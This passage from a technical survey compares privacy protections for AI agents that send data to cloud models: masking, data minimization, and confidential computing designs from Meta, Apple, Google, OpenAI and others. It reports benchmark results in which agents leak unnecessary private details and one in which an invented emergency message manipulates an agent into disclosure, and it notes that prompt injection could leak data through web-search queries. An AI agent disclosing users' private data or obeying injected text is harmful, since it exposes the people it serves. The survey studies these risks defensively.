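### SplitAgent: masking that depends on the task

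*SplitAgent* (She, 2026), a design for companies, changes its masking rules with the task. In a contract review, it replaces a firm's name with COMPANY_A, a payment of $150,000 with AMOUNT_LARGE and a due date in mid-March with DATE_Q1. The cloud model can still assess the clause because the labels give the payment's rough size and the quarter it is due. In a code review, the software on the company's side would keep the structure of the code but remove passwords and internal addresses.

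Jianshu She tested SplitAgent on synthetic contracts, code, financial documents and customer-service records. It reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for a cloud model with access to all the data, 73.2% for a split with fixed masking rules and 69.2% for a local model. Its privacy score was 90.1%, compared with 79.7% for the fixed rules. Attempts to reconstruct hidden data, infer it or link separate sessions succeeded 11% of the time on average, compared with 53% under the fixed rules.

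This paper is weaker evidence than the PAAC results because its figures are inconsistent. According to its summary, adapting the masking to the task made the results 24.1% more useful than static methods did, but the detailed scores imply an improvement of 49% over simple patterns and 29% over software that recognizes names. The proposed protocol also sends an "abstraction map" to the cloud. If this is the table that links labels to real values, the provider could undo the masking.

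### What the provider can still infer or do

Even perfect masking reveals the kind of task. From the placeholders BALANCE and RENT, a provider can tell that someone is asking about household money. Placeholders for six guests, an allergy and a restaurant would reveal most of the dinner plan. Yuan and colleagues leave this information outside PAAC's protection because the cloud model needs it to plan.

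When asked to recover the hidden values from PAAC's masked text, Gemini recovered 0.7% of the numbers in maths problems and none of the names in family puzzles. But a real provider may know much more than Gemini did in this test, such as the user's name, payment details and earlier conversations. PlanTwin's file-matching test shows how much an attacker with the right background knowledge can infer from a masked description.

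All three designs focus on an honest-but-curious provider. As with encrypted inference, a dishonest provider could return a tool call that leaks private data. In PAAC, the device would automatically fill in the real values before running the call, so the masking would not help. PlanTwin offers more protection because its gatekeeper accepts only operations on a permitted list, but this depends on the list being sensible and on users reading what they approve.

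All the results come from benchmarks, and many of the documents and customers in them are invented. None of the experiments followed people using such an agent with their own mail and accounts over a long period. Real messages contain nicknames, private jokes and indirect references that a checklist of names, dates and amounts would miss.

### Protecting the agent's code and model on the device

A split works better with a stronger device model, but a company may not want to put its best model on a device where someone could copy it. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that run entirely on the user's device. It places the agent's code, the model and connected apps in separate virtual machines that the device's operating system cannot read. Before loading its code or model, each company uses remote attestation to check the virtual machine that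 will hold it. The main purpose is to protect the companies' property, but the user's data can also stay on the device because the model runs there.

The design uses a security feature of Arm processors that was not yet available in commercial hardware, so Abdollahi and colleagues tested it on a prototype board. The protection added less than 5.15% to the time an agent took to get an answer from a model, but a model with one billion parameters still took almost five minutes to answer a chat question and eight minutes to plan a trip. The researchers expect modern phones to be much faster. They exclude physical attacks and side channels from the threats they consider, which is a serious gap if a company wants to hide its model from the person holding the device.

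## Experiments that cut down what is sent to the cloud

A device can also protect private data by leaving it out of what it sends to the cloud, which is called data minimization. The provider then learns about the user's bank balance, for example, only if the cloud model needs it, whereas a placeholder such as BALANCE would still reveal that the balance matters to the task. Deciding what the model needs is hard because an agent built to complete tasks tends to send anything that might help.

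### Over-disclosure in a dental appointment

Seeam and colleagues count data as over-disclosed if the cloud model doesn't need it for the job the device gives it. In their main example, an agent books a dental appointment. The cloud model only looks for suitable dentists, while the device chooses one and makes the booking. The table shows the rules of PrivScope, their program for the user's device, applied to the data sent to the cloud model in a case like this.

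| Payload before | Why it is too much | Payload after |
|---|---|---|
| Exact home address | More specific than the search needs | City or neighbourhood |
| "Tooth pain" | More specific than the search needs | "Dental concern" |
| Insurance member number | Irrelevant to the search | Left out |
| Free times from scheduling a meeting | Left over from an earlier task | Left out |
| Names of providers from an old search | Left over from an earlier task | Left out |

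The device still uses the details it doesn't send to the cloud. When the cloud model returns a list of dentists, the device ranks them by distance from the exact address and compares their free appointments with the user's calendar. The provider still learns that someone wants a dentist, which Seeam and colleagues accept as unavoidable.

### Rewriting requests on the device

Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) built *PAPILLON*, an early system of this kind in which a small local model rewrites each request before it goes to the cloud, then combines the cloud model's answer with the original request. They tested it on PUPA, a collection of 901 real ChatGPT requests containing names, employers and other personal details. The requests come from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that users agreed to share.

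When PAPILLON used Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o mini in the cloud, a judge model rated its final response at least as good as ChatGPT's original one for 85.5% of the test requests. The rewritten requests still contained 7.5% of the personal details. Deleting the details instead leaked none of them, but it lowered GPT-4o mini's quality score from 88.2% to 77.2%.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.5% when it answered the original requests by itself, so using the cloud model added only four percentage points.

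Rewriting a user's request could also change the task. One user wanted to paraphrase a text message about a customer's clothes. The local model sent the cloud model a request to paraphrase a message on that subject, but left out the message itself. In another case, the local model turned a request to rewrite an email into a question about cheap transport.

PUPA's leakage score counts only explicit details, such as names and companies. Siyan and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions and sexual preferences are also private, but harder for software to extract.

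### Deciding what a task needs

More recent work relies on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. According to this theory, whether someone should share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which they share it. For example, it is appropriate to tell a restaurant about a guest's allergy, but the same fact would be out of place in a job application.

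*Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) applies this idea to cloud models. In its example, a user mentions a peanut allergy. The device should send this detail with a request for hiking snack ideas, but not with a request for a program that renames files. Software that always removes health information would wrongly remove the allergy from the first request, and software that removes only names and numbers would wrongly send it with the second.

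Huang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,167 requests, most of them synthetic, and labelled the details in each as either necessary for the task or private and unnecessary. They then used these labels to train a model with three billion parameters to rewrite requests. During training, a rewrite scored −1 if it contained any unnecessary private detail. Otherwise, its score was

*ρ*<sup>*α*</sup> × *L*

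Here *ρ* is the share of necessary details that the rewrite kept, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the first few details more weight. *L* is at most 1 and shrinks if the rewrite is longer than a reference version, so the model can't improve its score by padding the text.

Removing either part of the score made the results worse. Without the penalty for leaks, the model leaked something in 49.7% of the general requests, up from 8.0%. Without the reward for keeping necessary details, it kept 30% of them in medical questions, down from 71%.

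The table compares the trained model with other methods. GPT-4o was the cloud model. In the rows for PAPILLON and Huang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answer on the user's side. Presidio is Microsoft's software for finding and masking personal details. All figures are percentages.

| Method | General requests with a leak | Medical requests with a leak | General answers at least as good as GPT-4o's | Medical questions answered correctly |
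|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone, nothing sent | 0 | 0 | 87.2 | 60.7 |
| Presidio | 89.6 | 1.8 | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| PAPILLON | 3.0 | 46.7 | 92.2 | 49.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | 8.0 | 4.2 | 94.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o with the full request | Not applicable | Not applicable | 100 | 79.5 |

The new method's advantage is clearest in medicine, where the answer often depends on the sensitive details. PAPILLON leaked less on general requests, but on medical questions it did worse than the local model working alone. Even the new method scored almost 13 points lower than GPT-4o did when given the full question.

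A broader check, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, found many more leaks. It flagged at least one kind of leak in 68.4% of the new method's rewrites. In 39.6%, the remaining details could identify someone when combined, and in 23.0% a private detail had survived word for word. The training score covers only the details on each request's list, so it misses such combinations. The judge may also have counted details the task needed. In 6.6% of cases, the rewriter added a sensitive detail the user had never mentioned, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child's heart.

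### How PrivScope reduces an agent's payload

*PAPILLON* and *Need to Know* deal with single requests that a user typed. An agent also adds material from the user's profile and from earlier tasks, and Seeam and colleagues designed PrivScope for these larger payloads. It works in four steps:

1. The device splits the payload into separate details and records whether each came from the current request, from stored data or from an unknown source. It sets aside contact details, account numbers and payment data, which never go to the cloud.
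2. A small local model judges which of the other details the cloud model needs. If it is unsure, the detail stays on the device. Stored details may leave only if the request depends on them, for example because the user wants to avoid the previous dentist. Details of unknown source always stay, because the local model may have made them up.
3. The device makes each remaining detail less specific. An address can become a neighbourhood, a city or a region, and a date can become a range of days, a week or a month. Tests on sample tasks determine in advance how specific each type of detail must be.
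4. The cloud model returns a list of options, and the device uses the full private data to choose among them.

Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 synthetic requests for medical appointments. In one, the patient had eczema, worried about a sexually transmitted disease, worked nights and depended on an evening bus. A three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 running on a MacBook Pro reduced the payloads sent to the cloud, where three lightweight models searched for clinics. The methods compared with PrivScope included Presidio and a simple instruction to the local model to rewrite the payload with privacy in mind.

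| Result | Full payload | Presidio | Simple rewriting | PrivScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that revealed at least one sensitive fact | 96% | 94% | 97% | 88% |
| Sensitive facts revealed per task, on average | 81.2% | 58.2% | 63.2% | 56.0% |
| Attacker's score for recovering private values | 64.3% | 29.3% | 39.6% | 23.1% |
| Task success with GPT-4o mini | 87% | 73% | 86% | 82% |
| Task success with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
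| Task success with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| Added delay | None | 0.04 s | 2.0 s | 3.1 s |

PrivScope worked best on facts from the user's profile. It sent none of them, whereas the full payloads contained 17.7%. This is probably because the rule that keeps account details on the device doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Facts from earlier tasks were harder to keep from the cloud. The average share of stored sensitive facts that reached it fell from 9.5% to 3.3%, but 92% of tasks still revealed at least one. Because no profile facts leaked, these must have come from earlier tasks. The 92% also conflicts with the paper's figure of 88% for tasks that revealed any sensitive fact, stored or not.

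The privacy gains came with a drop in task success of about five percentage points for GPT-4o mini and Gemini. Claude Haiku mostly gave general advice instead of naming clinics, even with the full payload, so its results can't show how much minimization lowers task success. A task counted as successful if judge models found the cloud model's response usable, whether or not the agent booked a suitable appointment. With PrivScope, GPT-4o mini still suggested 54% of the clinics it had suggested for the full payload, and Gemini still suggested 70%.

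The delay depended on how much text the local model wrote. With four other local models, it ranged from 3.8 to 9.7 seconds, and one of the smallest models was the slowest because it wrote long payloads. The experiment allowed only one call to the cloud model per task, but an agent that made many calls would be delayed at each one.

### How an attacker recovered private details anyway

Seeam and colleagues tested what the reduced payloads still revealed by asking a language model to guess the original private values from them. A second model compared the guesses with the truth, giving one point for an exact or nearly exact guess and half a point for a partly correct one. PrivScope's 23.1% is therefore an average score with partial credit. It measures how well the attacker recovered private values such as a condition or location, not how often it could name the patient.

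Part of this recovery probably required little guessing. A clinic search must include some information about the patient's complaint, and PrivScope sent more than half of the sensitive facts in full or in an equally specific paraphrase. Other facts are easy to guess from their vaguer versions. For example, someone with a "dental concern" who wants an appointment soon may well have a toothache.

Details that are harmless individually can also reveal much more together. Only a few people might live in a certain neighbourhood, have a certain skin condition, work night shifts and prefer a certain kind of doctor. Removing the patient's name and insurance number doesn't change that, and the search would be useless if the local model made every remaining detail vague. Changing the local model made little difference. The attacker's score stayed between 19.4% and 23.8% with all five models.

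Siyan, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, try to measure this risk by estimating *k*, the number of people who share the traits in a request. Suppose a city has one million inhabitants, 1% of them are nurses and 2% of those nurses are pregnant. A request that mentions all three facts fits about 200 people:

*k* = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 200

In their system, a language model finds such traits and estimates the percentages from what it learned in training. Siyan, Yu and Hirschberg convert *k* to a score by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of 400 million, their rough estimate of the number of English speakers. The pregnant nurse would score about 27%, and a request that could come from any English speaker would score 100%.

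They added this score to the goals of the automatic process that improved PAPILLON's instructions. For this step, they collected 166 real requests in which people disclosed something about themselves, often without naming anyone. They then tested the new instructions on requests from PUPA. The cloud model was GPT-4o mini.

| Local model | Response quality before | Response quality after | Personal details leaked before | Personal details leaked after |
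|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% | 67.4% | 29.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 82.8% | 24.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.4% | 79.7% | 35.1% | 66.5% |

The new goal helped Llama 3.2 3B but made the two larger models leak more personal details. The process did not penalize such leaks directly, and the score for *k* hardly varied, so it mostly rewarded better responses. These three models' average score was already above 93% before the change. Scores may have been this high because the system assumed that a request could have come from any of the 400 million people if it found no trait it could estimate.

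Counting the people who fit a description addresses a gap in earlier tests, but this experiment doesn't show that doing so makes requests safer. The researchers acknowledge that they never checked the estimates against real population statistics.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Users and companies can already run software that removes direct identifiers. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal details in text and replaces them with labels. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machine, so the original text need not go to a server. It looks for eight kinds of information:

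- names of private individuals
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- private web addresses
- private dates
- account numbers
- secrets such as passwords

On PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of texts with labelled personal details, Privacy Filter found 98% of the details, and 94% of what it masked was correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 96%, rising to 97.4% after OpenAI corrected errors in the benchmark's labels. Performance can be much lower on unfamiliar material. In one test on specialized text, F1 was 54% until OpenAI trained the model on a small amount of similar text.

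These scores measure how well the model finds the eight kinds of information, not how much someone could infer from the text that remains. In OpenAI's example, the filter masks the names, phone number, project number and launch date in a work email. A reader of the masked email can still tell that the company plans to launch a product in the second quarter.

Personal conversations often contain even more revealing information outside the eight categories. In an example from Huang and colleagues, someone asks how to tell their partner about their father's schizophrenia, and adds that they are between jobs and running out of savings. Privacy Filter has no category for illness, employment or money troubles, so it would probably leave all of this in place. The model Huang and colleagues trained kept the father's illness, which the question was about, and removed the rest.

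The filter can also remove something the task needs, such as the date of a dinner. OpenAI warns that its Privacy Filter is not an anonymization tool and recommends human review for sensitive legal, medical and financial work.

### How well agents judge what is necessary

Other experiments test whether agents can decide what to share. They measure what an agent discloses to websites and other people, but the model provider still receives all the data. The results matter for data minimization because a program on the user's device has to make the same kind of decision about what to send to the cloud.

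*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks in copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a software-development site. Each agent also received a conversation or document that mixed useful information with private details irrelevant to the task. Agents using GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and similar models disclosed such details in about 10% to 46% of tasks. Most leaks occurred when an agent had to write a long text, such as a forum post.

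Privacy instructions with worked examples reduced GPT-4o's leakage rate from 36% to 9%, but its task success also fell, from 45.5% to 41.5%. Filtering the data beforehand with another model gave unsatisfactory results.

*AgentDAM* also concludes that models seem more careful about privacy when researchers ask them about it than when they act. But the comparison appears to use task-success scores in place of privacy scores, which weakens the evidence. If the privacy scores from the main results are used instead, GPT-4o still does worse when acting (64%) than when asked (92%), but both Llama models do better when acting.

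Newer and more capable agents still disclose too much. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents and other applications. In one task, an agent using GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background-check record in an update to a hiring manager about a job candidate. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Repeating each task five times increased the share by 4 to 19 percentage points.

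Guo and colleagues deliberately wrote instructions that encouraged unnecessary disclosure without asking for it, such as a request for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. These rates therefore don't estimate everyday behaviour or show that agents have become worse since *AgentDAM*. The agents could have avoided at least some leaks. In a similar benchmark, *Capable but Careless* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 completed two tasks without leaking data, while other agents had leaked data in the same tasks.

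The agents tested in *AgentCIScope* protected obvious identifiers much better than ordinary personal information. On average, they leaked credit-card details 17.1% of the time and US social security numbers 29.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Personal agents constantly handle bookings and preferences, which someone could also use to build a profile of the user.

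A designer can limit the data an agent receives instead of trusting its judgement. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) used one model to select the data for a task and another to talk to the outside party. The selecting model receives the user's instructions and data but none of the outside party's messages, so a dishonest outsider cannot manipulate it into releasing more. If the outsider needs something else, the agent has to ask the user.

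In tests with invented user profiles, an ordinary agent based on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. A single message inventing an emergency reduced this to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97% against the same kind of message. But each profile consisted of 26 labelled fields, such as age and allergies, which are far easier to sort than years of email. *GapLeak* (2026) also objects that data minimization limits what data an agent may use without limiting what it can access.

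AirGapAgent protects users from outsiders rather than from the provider. The model that selects which data to share has to read all the available data, so if it runs in the cloud, its provider can read the data too. Running the model on the user's device would solve this, but a small local model would have to make decisions that much stronger cloud models often get wrong.

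## Confidential computing: the published designs of Apple, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others

With confidential computing, the device sends the cloud model the full payload, so it doesn't have to decide what to leave out. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which hides the data from the machine's operator. Inside the TEE the data is plaintext, so an ordinary language model can work on it at almost its usual speed.

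The device has to verify the machine by remote attestation before it sends anything. The design also has to stop a provider from routing one person's requests to a specially prepared machine. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains how one large service tries to do this.

### One request through WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot normally read them. WhatsApp's Private Processing lets users ask an AI model to summarize unread messages or suggest replies without giving Meta access to the messages. For example, one of the six dinner guests could ask for a summary of a long group chat about possible dates for the dinner. Private Processing runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

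1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, a token which proves that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose app it is. This keeps outsiders off the service without telling Meta who the user is. The phone downloads the public keys for this step from Fastly, a separate network company. If Meta distributed the keys itself, it could give one user a unique key and recognize that person's requests by it.
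2. The phone encrypts a connection request for Meta's gateway and sends it through a relay that Fastly runs. The relay removes the phone's internet address. Fastly can see who is connecting but not what they send, while Meta can open this outer layer but cannot see where it came from.
3. The gateway checks the token and picks a protected virtual machine by region and workload. Meta doesn't know whose request it is routing, so it cannot steer one person's messages to a machine that someone has tampered with.
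4. The virtual machine sends the phone an attestation report signed by the AMD chip. The phone checks the signature and looks for proof that the software is on a public log kept by Cloudflare, another network company. If a check fails, the phone sends no messages. This stops Meta from substituting an ordinary server or unlisted software.
5. The phone and the virtual machine set up an encrypted session, and the phone sends the messages. Meta's other servers pass them along but have no key to read them.
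6. A program called the orchestrator receives the messages and calls one or more models in other protected virtual machines, after checking their attestation too. Some of these models classify content, and Meta hides the amount of traffic to them because it could reveal the result.
7. The summary returns to the phone in encrypted form. The orchestrator has no database, and the model's server discards its intermediate results along with the request. An intruder who broke in the next day would find no old messages.

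Some features use the relay only to choose the virtual machine and then connect to it directly, which can reveal the user's internet address to Meta. To keep anyone from steering these users to a particular machine, Meta relies on random selection, a minimum number of machines to choose from and strict limits on retries. Meta could still learn when a particular address used the service.

### How the phone checks the software

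Attestation relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing one character of a file changes its whole hash. When a virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip calculates the hash of the firmware and the core of the operating system. That software checks the next layer, and so on up to the program that handles the messages. Each chip signs its attestation report with its own key. AMD's certificates connect this key to a root key that Meta has built into the WhatsApp app.

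The signature alone would not be enough. As *OpenPcc* explains, someone on the network could forward a genuine report but replace the encryption key that came with it. The phone would then encrypt its data for the wrong party. Meta prevents this by including a hash of the key in the signed report, and OpenPcc, an open research design for the same kind of service, does it with this formula:

*h* = SHA-512(*nonce* ‖ *public key*)

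SHA-512 is a standard hash function, the nonce is a random number used only once, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The device calculates *h* from the key it received and compares it with the *h* in the report. If an attacker swapped the key, the values would not match, and the attacker could not correct the report without the signing key. The nonce prevents an old report from being reused for a new attestation.

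An attacker might also start an old version of the software that has a known flaw. Meta therefore gives each version an expiry date, and the basic virtual machine expires within weeks. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and each copy of the list is valid for 24 hours. The virtual machine takes the time from an authenticated source when it starts and from a counter in the AMD chip after that, so the server's operator cannot set the clock back.

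### What outsiders can find in the log

Cloudflare's log contains hashes, so it proves that a file existed at a certain time without revealing its contents. Meta gives eligible researchers the files for three kinds of log entry: programs, lists of withdrawn versions and the identities of approved machines. It keeps the models and their system prompts (standing instructions) private.

Meta points out that none of these private files contains executable code. A malicious model file therefore could not open a back door in the usual sense. But a system prompt can change what a model does with a user's messages, including which details it puts into a web search. Outsiders could tell from the log that Meta had changed the prompt, but not what the change was.

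Meta also acknowledges that its log is a simple list. Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into a single hash. Anyone who has saved this hash can detect if an entry is later removed. Apple promises this kind of protection for its log, but Meta's users have to rely more on Cloudflare not to rewrite Meta's log.

Both companies may publish a program after they start running it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days. Meta typically takes up to 90 days, and sometimes longer, when a program contains a security fix that its suppliers have asked it to keep secret. A harmful version could therefore run before any outsider had examined it. The log entry would remain as evidence, which should deter a company that cares about its reputation, but the messages would already have leaked.

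### What still leaves the protected machine

Engineers need some information from a service to keep it running. Meta has removed remote login from the virtual machines and lets text logs out only if they match a list of approved patterns. The list is part of the attested software, so Meta cannot extend it secretly. Meta exports numerical data, such as memory use, at intervals it considers too coarse to reveal anything about a message.

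Web search can expose more private data. When a question needs current information, a model in the virtual machine writes a search query and sends it in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity. It limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and it shows the user the exact queries sent. Users can also turn web search off.

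Web search weakens Meta's defense against prompt injection. The white paper's threat table states that planted text cannot expose data to outsiders because features built on Private Processing don't share data with them. But its section on web search gives prompt injection as one reason for the limit of five queries. Five queries of 100 characters could carry an address, a password or the substance of a short message. An agent that could also send mail or make bookings would have many more ways to leak data.

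### Apple's five requirements

Apple's Private Cloud Compute preceded Meta's service and originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple set five requirements for it in 2024:

1. *Stateless computation.* A server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards. Each time the server restarts, it generates a new random key for its disk, which makes anything left there unreadable.
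2. *Enforceable guarantees.* The protection has to come from technical limits that researchers can analyse. It must not depend on outside equipment, so the load balancers that distribute requests have no keys to decrypt them.
3. *No privileged runtime access.* Staff must have no way around the protection, even during an outage, and no means of adding software to a running server.
4. *Non-targetability.* An attacker must not be able to go after particular users without a broad attack on the system, which Apple would be likely to notice.
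5. *Verifiable transparency.* Researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the servers handling real requests run the same version.

Apple's non-targetability requirement addresses physical attacks, which software alone cannot prevent. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat the protection on a few servers. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the case, and checks them again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. To limit what a compromised server could read, the phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. The load balancer that proposes the group receives no information about whose phone sent the request.

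In a hypothetical system where an attacker controls 10 of 10,000 servers and a phone encrypts each request for five servers chosen at random, a single request would have about a 0.5% chance of including a compromised server. If an agent took 100 steps, each using a new group of five, the chance that at least one step included a compromised server would be about 39%. Because an agent resends its history, a late step could reveal most of the task. The attacker still couldn't choose whose task was exposed.

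### A credential that does not identify the user

Like Meta, Apple hides the phone's address behind a relay run by another company. Apple uses RSA blind signatures for its single-use credentials, which let a server sign a number without seeing it. In the toy version below, all arithmetic is modulo 55, Apple's secret exponent is 27, and the public exponent is 3.

1. The phone picks a random token, 9, and a random disguise, 2. It multiplies 9 by 2³, which gives 72, or 17 modulo 55. It sends Apple the 17.
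2. Apple checks that the device may use the service. It raises 17 to the power of 27, which gives 8 modulo 55, and returns the 8.
3. The phone divides 8 by its disguise and gets 4, which is a valid signature for the token 9.
4. The phone later sends 9 and 4 with an anonymous request. The service calculates 4³, which is 64, or 9 modulo 55. This matches the token, so Apple must have signed it.

When Apple signed, it saw only 17. Other tokens, disguised differently, would also have produced 17, so Apple cannot tell which device received the signature for 9. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, which prevents anyone from working out the secret exponent.

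### Extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres

*OpenPcc* objects that Apple both runs the original service and makes the chips used to attest it. If someone inside Apple compromised the hardware or its certificates, outsiders would have no independent evidence of this. The photographs and the outside observer help, but the attestation still depends on Apple's own certificate.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes a version that runs in Google's data centres on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, plus Google's Titan security chip. For every component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation must trace back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the chip or key at which a chain of checks begins. A thief who stole one vendor's signing key would still have to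 defeat the other vendor's check to pass off a false machine as genuine.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Attestation alone might confirm that a chip is genuine without revealing that someone altered the server around it before delivery. The ledger makes it possible to detect a machine that Apple hasn't registered, and nobody could remove a suspicious machine's entry unnoticed.

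Apple includes the software outside the virtual machine in its trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Most confidential computing designs treat that software as hostile and rely on encryption to keep it out. But an attacker who controls the surrounding system may learn something through side channels even when memory encryption works, so Apple promises to publish this software too and to remove administrators' access to it. Apple also puts the decryption keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the program that reads requests would not directly expose them.

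Apple alone decides which software its devices trust on Google's servers. Google therefore cannot introduce its own version, but users depend on Apple's choices and on the researchers who examine them.

### How Apple divides the work between phone and cloud

Apple built its five current models with Google. Two run on the device, including one with three billion parameters, and the others run on Private Cloud Compute. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained*, one of the cloud models runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's servers. Apple uses Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and agents' use of tools, so an agent is likely to send its long, detailed payloads to the newest part of the system. Apple gives the cloud model whatever data the task requires and relies on the hardware to protect that data. PAAC and PlanTwin, the split designs that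 mask or describe private data, would instead hide the real values from the cloud model.

Apple introduced the Google Cloud service gradually. It warned in June that the full set of protections would arrive during a summer preview. In July, *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026) reported a new notice for features that send data to Google Cloud. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reported that Apple released its new assistant, Siri AI, to the public with iOS 27 on September 14. The same update added an optional setting that lets Apple use people's data to improve its models as well as to answer their requests.

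InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple was keeping its own servers running alongside Google's and that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions they were using.

Researchers can already examine the original system in some depth. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) introduced a security guide, tools for running the software on a Mac and rewards for reporting flaws. For the Google Cloud version, Apple promised researchers all the programs, similar tools, access to live machines in a research mode and an updated guide later in 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists changes to the guide on July 7 and August 14. In July, Apple added descriptions of eight general design principles, such as stateless computation. Neither change shows that Apple has published the promised details about Google Cloud.

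### Designs from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* describes protected environments built around TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Devices connect to these environments using attestation and end-to-end encryption, and Google states that its employees cannot read the data. According to *OpenPcc*, the service also uses AMD's memory encryption, but Google does not publish the service's programs or their source code.

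*OpenPcc* is inconsistent about whether anyone other than Google vouches for the hardware. Its comparison table credits Private AI Compute with full separation between the service and the root of trust, but its text groups Google with Apple because Google makes the TPUs and issues their certificates. The text is more persuasive for the TPUs, which run most of the model's computation, although AMD can vouch independently for the CPUs.

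Anthropic published a white paper on confidential inference in 2025. *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level design in which the user's data stays inside a secure enclave and a loader program outside communicates with the enclave over a secure channel. Anthropic released no deployable version, programs or source code with the paper. *OpenPcc*'s comparison is again inconsistent, because the text says the design includes remote attestation but the table marks it as absent. Neither claim is strong evidence, since outsiders cannot run the system.

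OpenAI announced its Private Intelligence package for businesses on September 29, 2026. On November 25 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had begun testing one part of the package, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and that outsiders can verify the hardware's security. The encryption must apply to the memory and connections around the model, not to the model's own calculations. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Private Inference is an alpha version with no published price. The package's other part combines zero data retention with automated safety checks that don't require OpenAI's staff to read the content.

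The pilot is for businesses, but OpenAI may extend the technology to personal agents. In a job advertisement, the company wrote that its Private Computing team was working on features for ChatGPT, the developer interface and future consumer devices.

OpenPcc uses hardware that anyone can buy. Its prototype runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, and a service run by Intel checks both chips and signs a single statement for the user's device. The researchers aim to let outsiders build the whole system from source code and get exactly the hashes that appear in the attestation. Outside researchers can use Apple's published programs to confirm what is running on its system, but they cannot rebuild all of it.

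The prototype is less strict about the hardware. The user's device accepts a processor even if the attestation marks its security updates as out of date or its software as needing further protection. This makes testing easier, but a public service would need a stricter rule because known flaws are the easiest for an attacker to exploit.

| Design | Who may use it | Whose hardware | What outsiders can inspect | In service |
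|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute in Apple's data centres | Users of recent Apple devices | Apple | All production programs and some source code | Yes |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Users of certain new Apple features | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Apple has promised all programs and access to research machines | Yes, introduced as a preview in summer 2026 |
| Private Processing | WhatsApp users | AMD and NVIDIA | Programs, for eligible researchers, but not models or system prompts | Yes |
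| Private AI Compute | Users of compatible Google features | Google and AMD | No programs or source code, according to *OpenPcc* | Yes |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | Design only | Not tied to a released system | The white paper | No deployable version released with the paper |
| Private Inference | A small group of OpenAI's business customers | Isolated hardware with attestation | Evidence of the hardware's security, according to Faisal | Pilot since November 25, 2026 |
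| OpenPcc | Anyone with suitable hardware | Intel and NVIDIA | Source code for the whole system | Research prototype |

### What attestation leaves to trust

A design document states a company's intentions, gives outsiders specific promises to check, and can reveal weaknesses. Meta acknowledges in its white paper, for example, that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its links to other GPUs, and that AMD's protection does not cover some side-channel attacks.

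Attestation helps outsiders check whether the running system matches the design. The phone confirms that the running programs are the ones in the log, and researchers can compare those programs with the design. Outside audits provide some evidence about what a phone cannot check. For example, Apple commissioned an audit of the system that prepares its servers for use.

Attestation identifies the code that is running, but it doesn't show that the code is free of flaws. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports a reward for a serious flaw in a system with all the checks described above. A valid attestation report also doesn't mean that the code acts in the user's interest. If a provider openly listed a program that made the agent prefer restaurants paying a commission, the phone would accept it like any other.

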